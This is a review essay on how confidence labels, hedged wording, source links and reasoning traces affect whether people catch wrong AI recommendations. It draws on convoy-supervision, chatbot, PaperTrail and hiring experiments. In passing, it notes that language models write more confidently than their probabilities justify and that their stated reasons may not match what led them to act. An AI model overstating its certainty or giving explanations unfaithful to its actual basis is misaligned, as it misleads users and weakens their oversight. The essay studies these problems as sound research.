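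Suspicion alone does not help here. Of 50 recommendations with the weaker label, 30 are right and 20 are wrong. If the label makes people reject an extra tenth of each group, they avoid two bad plans and lose three good ones. When there are two options, rejecting advice indiscriminately improves decisions only if the advice is wrong more than half the time. In an earlier study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. Some of those pilots rejected all such advice, which would have served them well on average, and the confidence display did reduce overreliance.

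People slowed down when confidence was low, but the extra time did not significantly improve their discrimination, even with the fuller display. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to study that display more closely, so that the two kinds of information would work better together. A clearer prompt might work better. If the display showed "rain data missing for vehicle 1" instead of "somewhat confident", the operator would know what to check. Mercado and colleagues' experiment used uncertainty statements of this kind, and people did catch more errors.

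The participants also had only one task, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded warnings helped in earlier studies where people had a second task. Knowing which plans to check first might help a busy operator who cannot check them all, even if the same label doesn't help someone who has time to check every plan. These findings don't establish whether confidence displays help people who use chatbots, because a chatbot's answers are rarely a choice between two plans.

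### More reasoning and more wrong acceptances in a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest evidence that a display can show too much. Sixty people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles with an agent called RoboLeader. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, RoboLeader recommended a different route. Participants learned from command's messages whether the hazard was still there, and were supposed to reject the change if it had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command. Each person received 18 recommendations, 6 of them wrong.

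The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader's message. The first contained only a recommendation to change route. The second added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third also gave the age of the report on which the recommendation was based, such as one hour.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
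| Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust in RoboLeader (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason for RoboLeader's recommendations accepted far fewer wrong recommendations than people who did not (p = 0.001). They also rejected slightly more right ones, but this difference was not significant. From the reason, they knew what to look for in the messages from command. For example, a recommendation meant to avoid fog was out of date if command had reported that the fog was gone. Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit (p = 0.016 compared with the reason alone).

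Wright and colleagues call this a return of *complacency*, which they measured by counting the wrong recommendations people accepted. They think the age of the report made the situation ambiguous. A participant who saw that the fog report was an hour old had to decide whether it was too old, and perhaps remember when command's message had arrived, while also watching the cameras.

These participants may have been confused rather than complacent. The researchers treated short decision times as another sign of complacency, but when people accepted wrong advice, those who had seen the report's age took longer on average (7.9 seconds) than those who had seen only the reason (6.1 seconds), although the difference was not significant. The extra information also did not harm everyone, since six of the 12 participants who made no mistakes, out of 60 in total, had seen the report's age. Some people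 may have known how to use it while others did not, in which case training could help more than removing it.

The other measures would have given a misleading picture of these displays. The people who accepted the fewest wrong recommendations reported the least trust in RoboLeader and rated it the least usable. Those who saw the report's age scored higher on questions about what was around the convoy than those who saw only the reason, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. A designer who relied on questionnaires and awareness tests would probably have chosen the version with the report's age, even though people made better decisions with the reason alone.

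In a second experiment, participants also saw icons for possible hazards on the alternative route. Seeing RoboLeader's reasoning now had little effect on how many wrong recommendations they accepted. Showing the age of the report again seemed to do harm, but this time participants decided faster, which fits complacency better. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) reports that people with more information about the surroundings rejected more recommendations, regardless of how much of RoboLeader's reasoning they saw. Results also depended more on differences between operators.

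The second experiment suggests that information about the agent partly substitutes for information about the world. In the first experiment, operators knew nothing specific about the alternative route, so RoboLeader's reason was one of the few things they could check. Once the map showed both routes, they could judge the recommendation more directly. A designer with limited screen space should therefore consider whether a better map would help operators more than a fuller explanation of the agent's reasoning.

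### Why reviews of these displays disagree

Bhaskara reviewed the five studies available in 2017 and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further. Results for trust conflicted. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose once the display included uncertainty. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the display included predicted outcomes, but the gain was no longer significant when it also included uncertainty.

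Later reviews were more favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite three, published between 2020 and 2023, to support the claim that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without slowing people down or increasing their workload. They add that studies with experts in realistic settings, such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found better performance too. However, Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

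These conclusions are compatible. The favourable reviews support the claim that transparency *can* help, which a few good experiments are enough to show. A meta-analysis tests whether it helps on average. Ten studies may be too few to determine that if their results differ widely, and failing to find an average benefit does not show that there is none.

The studies' different results make sense because "more transparency" means something different in each. The fullest display in Mercado and colleagues' experiment showed people what the agent was unsure about, while the fullest one in the convoy experiment showed them how old a report was. The first display helped people reject wrong advice and the second made them accept more of it, so an average of the two effects would not describe either display.

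The choice of measure matters as much. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped Mercado and colleagues' participants with both right and wrong recommendations. In the convoy experiment it helped only with wrong ones, perhaps because people already accepted over 90 per cent of the right ones, which left little room to improve. Tatasciore and colleagues found a benefit only for right ones. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice in a similar vehicle task. A review that counts accepted good advice would thus be more favourable to transparency than one that counts rejected bad advice. The result of a review that combines the two would depend on how often each study's agent was wrong.

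The tasks also differed. Most participants in the experiments described here accepted or rejected recommendations, but those in the study by Selkowitz and colleagues monitored a robot and answered questions about it. That study therefore measured awareness, not whether people accepted the right plans. Given the results of the convoy experiment, it would be a mistake to treat better awareness as a substitute for better decisions.

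The evidence for showing operators the reason for a plan is stronger than the evidence for showing them everything on the SAT model's list. Designers should test each additional item to see whether it helps the operator decide what to check, as "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed" does, or gives her another fact to interpret.

### Plans shown by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's file system. Like the convoy's supervisor, its user has to decide whether to let it go ahead. The three levels apply easily. Suppose an agent is trying to free up space on her computer. At level 1, it shows that it will delete a folder. At level 2, it gives the reason, which is that the folder holds temporary files. At level 3, it shows that this will free 3 gigabytes, that the deletion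 is permanent, and that it has not checked whether other programs use the files.

The vehicle experiments suggest that the reason "temporary files" helps the user only if she can check it, so the agent's program should list the folder's contents beside it, much as the convoy's operators had messages from command. The statement about other programs identifies a specific gap that she can ask the agent to fill. A label such as "somewhat confident" would be less useful, because she might refuse harmless deletions along with harmful ones.

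The experiments apply less well to language-model agents for two other reasons. First, Mercado and colleagues' display was always accurate, and Tatasciore and colleagues' display showed the calculation behind the recommendation, including any mistakes. A language model's stated reasons are generated text and may not match what led it to act, so an operator who checks a reason and finds it sound could still approve a bad action. Second, the vehicle operators judged separate recommendations, whereas a language-model agent may take dozens of steps for one request. A user who has to approve every step may stop reading, but if she approves only the overall plan, she may not notice when the agent departs from it.

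An experimenter could test an agent's display much as the vehicle displays were tested. Some runs would contain a planted error, such as a folder of family photographs labelled as temporary files, and others would not. Participants would see the agent's actions alone, its actions and reasons, or its actions, reasons and predicted effects. The experimenter would count how often they stopped a faulty run before it did damage and how often they interrupted a sound one. The experimenter would also record what they told the agent to do next, because a user who stops one harmful deletion may go on to approve another.

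## Marking what to doubt: confidence, hedged wording and links to evidence

People who use a language model every day cannot check everything it writes. A display can help by pointing out what is most likely to be wrong. It can show a confidence figure beside each answer, or the chatbot can hedge with words such as "I'm not sure, but". Readers can use either to decide when to check an answer, and a link to the evidence helps them check it.

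### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers marked 80 per cent confident, 80 should be right, and if only 60 are, the system is overconfident. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

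ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 48 of them right (80 per cent). It gives another 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right (60 per cent). Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

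Even a well-calibrated confidence figure may not help a reader decide which answers to doubt. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time and marks every answer 70 per cent confident is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers carry the same figure. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

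Even a confidence figure that does well on both measures may not improve decisions. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It marks 50 answers 90 per cent confident and gets 45 right, and it marks the other 50 answers 60 per cent confident and gets 30 right. A user who always follows the system will be right 75 times. If she follows only the more confident answers and judges the rest herself, getting 35 of those 50 right will raise her total to 80. But questions that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. If she gets only 27 of them right, her total will be 72, which is lower than if she had ignored the figure and followed every answer.

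In the extreme case, she gets the same questions wrong as the AI. Her answers are then identical to the AI's, and no confidence figure can change her score. As with the confidence labels in the vehicle experiment, knowing that advice is doubtful is not enough to improve on it. The figure is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

### What readers infer from a chatbot's explanation

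Chatbots do not usually display a confidence figure, but researchers can often calculate one. On a multiple-choice question, they take the highest probability that the language model gives to A, B, C or D as its confidence in that answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared such figures with readers' own judgments. They used multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. For a small version of GPT-4o, they used trivia questions, asked the model whether its own answer was true, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence.

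The 301 participants each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's figure. The table gives the AUC for the 122 who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers' confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but people reading the models' explanations did little better than guess. They also overestimated how often the models were right, which may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions over all levels of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of them correctly. Readers used to more reliable answers would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does not explain the low AUC, because AUC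 depends on whether readers rated right answers above wrong ones, not on how many answers were right.

The other 179 people read answers in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident when the model expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

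Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the hedge matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently reliable. People who used one might learn to take the hedges more seriously, or they might stop noticing them.

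Better judgments did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the model's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the model alone, and the result with PaLM 2 was similar. When they overruled the model, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent of the same cases. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence did not raise their accuracy. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, so even when they correctly doubted an answer, they did not know a better one.

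Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their probabilities justify. The first is that developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. If the second reason is correct, designers should take the confidence figure before the model writes its explanation, as Steyvers and colleagues did for the multiple-choice questions.

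### Hedging in the first person

Small differences in wording can change how people respond to a hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88 per cent after "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be only four judgments, which could be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "sure" is too large for that.

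Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges improve decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, let them use any source, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which included links and were right on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half had an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

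People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. An unplanned analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that people answered more questions correctly because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

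That does not show that first-person hedges work better, because a significant result for one wording and a non-significant result for the other do not establish a difference between them. A difference is plausible, though. "There is uncertainty" could mean that doctors disagree, so the reader may see no point in looking further, while "I'm not sure" is clearly about the system's answer. But "I'm not sure" also makes the system sound like a person, whereas Viégas and Wattenberg wanted instruments that remind users they are talking to a machine.

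The experimenters chose at random which answers to hedge, so participants could not use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges could still help, because this search engine was wrong half the time and people could look elsewhere. Suppose people who doubt an answer do their own search and are right 70 per cent of the time. Their accuracy on those answers rises by 20 percentage points if the system is right 50 per cent of the time, but falls by 20 points if it is right 90 per cent of the time. In a more accurate system, hedges help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers.

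Microsoft, where most of these researchers worked, cites the experiment when it recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance. One of its sample phrases is "I am 60% confident that…", which the experiment does not directly support because Kim and colleagues tested hedges in words, not figures. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

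Two other studies, both cited by Kim and colleagues, support showing a system's confidence or uncertainty in numbers and charts. In the first, by Bansal and colleagues, people did better at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw the system's numerical confidence. In the second, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, people valued houses using a chart of dots that showed the system's uncertainty, which made them slow down and think more analytically.

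### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A hedge does not tell the reader what might be wrong with an answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reviews several recent attempts to give more specific help. In a 2025 study by Kim and others, explanations led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. The study also identified inconsistencies within an answer as a separate sign of unreliability.

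These findings fit the theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check an answer if checking takes little enough effort. A source reduces that effort, and an inconsistency can reduce it to almost nothing. If a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and two sentences later that it opened in 1937, the reader knows without looking anything up that at least one date is wrong. But a wrong answer can be consistent, so the absence of contradictions is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Designers could make inconsistencies easier to find by generating several answers to the same question and highlighting where they differ.

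Highlighting doubtful words has had mixed results. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, one laboratory study found that it helped people catch errors. In a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues, marking uncertainty on individual words reduced overreliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Withholding the direct answer had the same drawbacks. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective, which is surprising because it is the same for every answer, right or wrong.

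Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that citations can raise people's trust, even though language models sometimes invent them or misrepresent what the cited work says. A reader who sees a link and does not open it may become more confident for no good reason.

### PaperTrail: claims matched to evidence

PaperTrail was designed to make such checks easier for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers. An ordinary citation points to a document or passage, and the reader has to work out which statements it supports. PaperTrail breaks the papers and the chatbot's answers into individual claims and matches the claims in the answers to those in the papers.

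The software first uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the claims from each paper, then finds sentences in the paper that could be evidence for them. When a user asks a question, the chatbot writes an answer and Gemini extracts its claims. The software selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and Gemini matches them to claims in the answer that mean the same thing. Teal cards show the relevant claims that the answer includes, and red cards show those it omits. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. Users can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim from a paper and its evidence.

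Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers from NASA. Each person edited two drafts, of about 300 words each, that Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism from reviewers. While editing, participants could question a chatbot about the papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a comparison interface for the other, which linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers. The table gives the averages.

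| | Linked passages | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, but reliance did not change significantly. The researchers calculated reliance by comparing the final text with the draft, ignoring common words such as "the":

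reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer text)

Someone who replaced 30 of 150 words would score 1 − 30/150 = 0.8, and someone who left the draft unchanged would score 1.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference between trust and behaviour. Learning the new interface may have taken attention away from editing. Participants may also have distrusted the language model but trusted PaperTrail to alert them to problems, and so felt less need to edit. Finally, some may have become more trusting and others less, so that the changes in their editing cancelled out.

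The participants' comments best support the first explanation. More than half mentioned a lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a question that was not on its prepared list. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained of a cluttered screen that let them read only a line or two at a time. They wanted to check the text but found it too much work, as the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict.

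Martin-Boyle and colleagues support the third explanation with two correlations. With linked passages, people who trusted the model more also edited the draft less (0.57). With PaperTrail, this correlation almost disappeared (0.06). But with only 26 people, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so it is weak evidence about whether the participants had split into two groups.

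Another possible explanation is that PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, while the reliance score measured changes to the draft, which had no annotations. Participants who saw that an answer omitted a claim learned that the language model's answers could be incomplete, but not which sentences of the draft to change. To act on their lower trust, they had to ask about a particular statement, read the cards and apply what they learned to the draft. Marking unsupported sentences in the draft itself would be a fairer test of whether such information changes behaviour.

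The reliance score also does not account for how important each edit is. Deleting one false sentence might improve the draft more than rewriting half of it, yet barely change the score. The researchers did not assess the quality of the final texts, so they cannot tell whether participants edited the right things. They also did not measure how accurate the chatbot's answers were, so it is unclear whether the fall in trust was justified. Any short answer about four long papers must leave out some relevant claims, and a column of red cards might make even a good answer look bad.

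The small sample further limits the conclusions. With 26 people, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on editing. The study also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed it. Some had spent under ten minutes on each task without using the system's features, some had typed gibberish, and some said that delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers made these exclusions without looking at the main results, but many people outside experiments skip slow verification tools. The remaining 26 were probably more willing to use the tool than most people.

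### Checking and challenging in real conversations

Experiments show how people respond to sources and hedges supplied by researchers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined how often these features appear in real conversations and what users do next. They analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats recorded.

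In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. Of these answers, 31.9 per cent appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a written web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include one.

These figures probably overstate the gap. Biswas and Lin identified appeals to authority by searching for phrases, and in a small manual check only about two-thirds of the matches were correct. Correcting for this gives about 16 appeals for every web address, instead of 24. The records may also lack links that users saw on their screens. Only 0.5 per cent of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search service that cites its sources, contain a web address, and the exported ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no separate field for sources.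 The 1.33 per cent is therefore the share of answers with a web address in the saved text, which may be lower than the share that gave users a source to open.

A language model sorted the users' replies into checking, challenging and accepting. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", and *challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. A reply counted as *accepting* if the user just carried on. Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the answers. One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89 per cent of the checking labels and 92 per cent of the challenging labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

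Users were slightly more likely to check answers that expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, length, model and position in the conversation, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10 per cent higher for these answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4 per cent higher. If users normally checked 20 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 22 for every 100 when the answers expressed uncertainty. The pattern was clearer in conversations about technical help, where uncertain answers had an 8 per cent higher ratio of checking to accepting and a 14 per cent lower ratio of challenging to accepting.

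Some answers came with a reasoning trace, the text a language model produces before its answer. In information-seeking conversations, these answers were associated more with challenging than with checking. Overall, traces were associated more with challenging in ShareChat but more with checking in WildChat. A consistent effect on readers should not reverse between collections, so differences in users, models or tasks probably explain part of the pattern.

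These associations do not establish effects, because the hedges were not assigned at random and a chatbot is more likely to hedge when a question is difficult. Suppose a user describes a computer fault that could have several causes, the chatbot writes that a driver "may" be responsible, and the user asks whether it is sure. She might have asked the same thing after a confident answer, because the fault is hard to diagnose. Adjusting for topic does not solve this, since easy and hard questions can share a topic. Biswas and Lin also analysed each feature separately, so an association with uncertainty may partly reflect disclaimers or other features in the same answers.

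The records also miss most checking outside the chat. A user who opened a link, found that the answer was right and moved on to her next question would count as accepting it. This gap is serious for any comparison of sources and hedges, because a good source lets people check without asking the chatbot. In a separate analysis, users more often checked and challenged answers that included web addresses. Links may have helped people find errors, or people may have asked for links when they already had doubts.

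The features of an answer were poor predictors of what the user did next, with an AUC of 0.55. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation together gave an AUC of 0.59. Both scores are close to 0.5, which is what random guessing would achieve. Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged at least about 70 per cent of the answers. These conversations were most common when people wanted technical help or information, and less common when they wanted help with writing.

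### Whether people check only what they distrust

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, two-thirds of whom used chatbots daily, and found no detectable relation between trust and checking. The correlation between agreeing with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and saying that one double-checks information before acting on it was 0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). This result does not support designers' common assumption that people check an answer because they distrust it. If that assumption were correct, people would check less when they trusted a system more, and a confidence display would work by lowering trust in doubtful answers.

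Many participants described checking as a habit. About 67 per cent said they double-checked answers, although only 16 per cent said they did not trust them. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but added, "i always check the response". When asked what they always verify, 68 per cent chose facts and 52 per cent numbers, but only 37 per cent creative ideas. This suggests that people check because an error would matter, even when they trust the chatbot.

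The correlation of 0.01 does not firmly establish that trust and checking are unrelated. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, which was still not significant but is consistent with a weak tendency for trusting people to check less. A single question also measures trust or checking imprecisely, which makes real correlations look smaller. Most participants were young students, many of them in computing or engineering, and they may have overstated how often they check.

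The survey also compared different people, while a confidence display is meant to influence how one person treats different answers. Someone may trust chatbots in general, check facts out of habit and still check more carefully when an answer begins with "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that hedges can have this effect, so they can still be useful despite the survey's findings. But the survey is evidence against the idea that designers must lower people's general trust in a chatbot to make them check its answers.

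PaperTrail's results support the same conclusion, since participants trusted the language model less but did not edit more. They complained about time and clutter, which suggests that a faster system with fewer cards might have increased their editing more than a further fall in trust would have. When Pyae's participants were asked what would make them confident enough to stop double-checking, they most often asked for sources, followed by an account of the chatbot's reasoning. One said that nothing would, because the chatbot is "an inherently probabilistic tool."

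## Showing a language model's reasoning: the hiring experiment

Participants in Pyae's survey wanted an account of the chatbot's reasoning as well as its sources. Many language models already write something similar, a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers introduced these traces because they make answers more accurate, but chatbots now also display them, often in shortened form, and users naturally read them as explanations.

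Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing a language model's reasoning affects people who know something the AI does not. These people have the best reason to overrule the AI. For example, a manager who has interviewed a candidate has an impression of her that isn't in the résumé. The preregistered experiment had 752 participants.

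### A score that only the human can see

Participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the researchers generated the right decisions with a formula:

log-odds of hiring = constant + 1.0 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

Each extra personality point multiplies the odds of getting the job by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If a candidate with a personality score of 2 has a 20 per cent chance of getting the job (odds of 1 to 4), an otherwise identical candidate with a score of 3 has a chance of about 53 per cent. Participants had to work out the pattern from ten past decisions.

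For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw the personality score, but the AI did not. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first phase and less accurate in the second. For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, but did not learn during the task which ones were correct.

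The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three displays. One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", followed by the recommendation. Another also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and the last group saw a longer text with three separate reasons. The reasoning appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot.

In one example, the candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief text said the company should not hire this candidate because it had rejected someone with the same experience score and an education score of 4. The long text added that the company had hired someone with an education score of 1 only when that person's experience score was 5, and that this candidate resembled people it had rejected. These claims are accurate, but education and experience explain the ten past decisions poorly. The company had hired someone who scored 4 for education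 and 2 for experience, but rejected someone who scored 4 for both. Differences in personality scores, which participants could see in the second phase, might explain this.

### More agreement and a smaller gain in accuracy

The table shows agreement with the AI's recommendations as a percentage and the gain in accuracy from the first phase to the second in percentage points.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
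|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the personality score | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with the personality score | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy with the score | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

What Chen and colleagues call "trust" is agreement with the AI, which measures reliance. In the first phase, agreeing more often was sensible because the AI was better at the task. The increase in agreement was significant with the long reasoning (p = 0.005) and just short of significance with the brief reasoning (p = 0.053). In the second phase, people had better information than the AI, yet those who saw either kind of reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often than those who saw none (p < 0.001 for both).

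All three groups became much more accurate and agreed with the AI less when they had the personality score. But the gain in accuracy was significantly smaller with brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and with long reasoning (p = 0.002) than with no reasoning.

These effects are modest. A change of four percentage points in agreement is less than one decision in 20, and the difference between gains of 18.2 and 15.0 points is about two-thirds of a decision in 20. The difference in gains probably overstates the harm, because the gain depends on accuracy in both phases, and Chen and colleagues write that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first. For example, if accuracy rose from 60 to 78.2 per cent without reasoning and from 61.5 to 76.5 per cent with long reasoning, the gains would match those in the table, but people with long reasoning would be only 1.7 points less accurate in the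 second phase. Nearly half of the difference in gains would come from their better start.

The length of the reasoning made no significant difference to agreement. This surprised Chen and colleagues, since researchers on persuasion have generally found that more elaborate arguments persuade more, and Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer. This result suggests that a designer cannot solve the problem just by cutting the text to one paragraph.

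### What the design rules out

Anchoring on the AI's answer cannot explain why the displays had different effects. Participants committed to a decision before they saw the recommendation, and the group that saw only a spinner also got recommendations. Any effect the answer alone had on final decisions was therefore present in all three groups.

Participants had little reason to assume that the AI had considered everything they had, which might otherwise have led them to defer to it. Before the second phase, the researchers told them that the AI lacked the personality score and had them study the ten past decisions again with the scores included. The AI's reasoning covered only education and experience, so anyone who read it was reminded that the score was missing. Some participants may have forgotten this while going through 20 candidates, but that could have happened in any group.

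The most likely remaining explanation is that people find a recommendation more convincing when it comes with a reason, as seemed to happen with the explanations of loan decisions. The experiment does not show how this works, because the researchers did not measure what participants thought of the reasoning.

The artificial task also limits the conclusion. Participants' private knowledge was a number from 1 to 5, whereas a real manager's is a vague impression. She might find an impression easier to argue away than a number, or hold on to it more firmly because she met the candidate herself. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about experts, who could be more confident in their own judgment or more impressed by reasoning in the jargon of their field. About 60 per cent of the participants had some experience of hiring, but it would have helped little with an invented formula. Unlike the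 participants, a manager at work would also see how some of her hires turned out, and with an ordinary chatbot she could type in what she knew and ask again.

### Raw traces and rewritten ones

Participants in the hiring experiment read rewritten versions of the model's reasoning because the original was too long. The researchers used a language model to do the rewriting. For the long version, they told it to give three alternative reasons supporting the final decision, in the first person, as though it were still working the decision out. They told it to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the brief version.

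Chen and colleagues had a good argument for expecting a model's reasoning to help, because it contains self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, and nobody designed it to persuade. The rewriting probably removed most of those warning signs, so participants read a one-sided argument that looked like live thinking. The results are therefore more relevant to chatbots that show polished summaries than to those that show the full reasoning.

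Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared raw traces with rewritten ones. They gave 125 people, 25 for each display, eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but rarely solve the problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered half the problems correctly, and participants earned a bonus for identifying which ones. The table gives the percentage of answers they accepted.

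| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

People who saw the raw reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. For the raw trace, these figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with the answer alone (47.3 per cent) and lower with the trace (41.9 per cent). The results for the one-sided argument fit the paper's conclusion better, since that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

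People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. This is a promising idea for a display because it gives readers a reason to doubt as well as to agree. But each figure in the right-hand column comes from about 100 judgments (25 people judging four wrong answers each), so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

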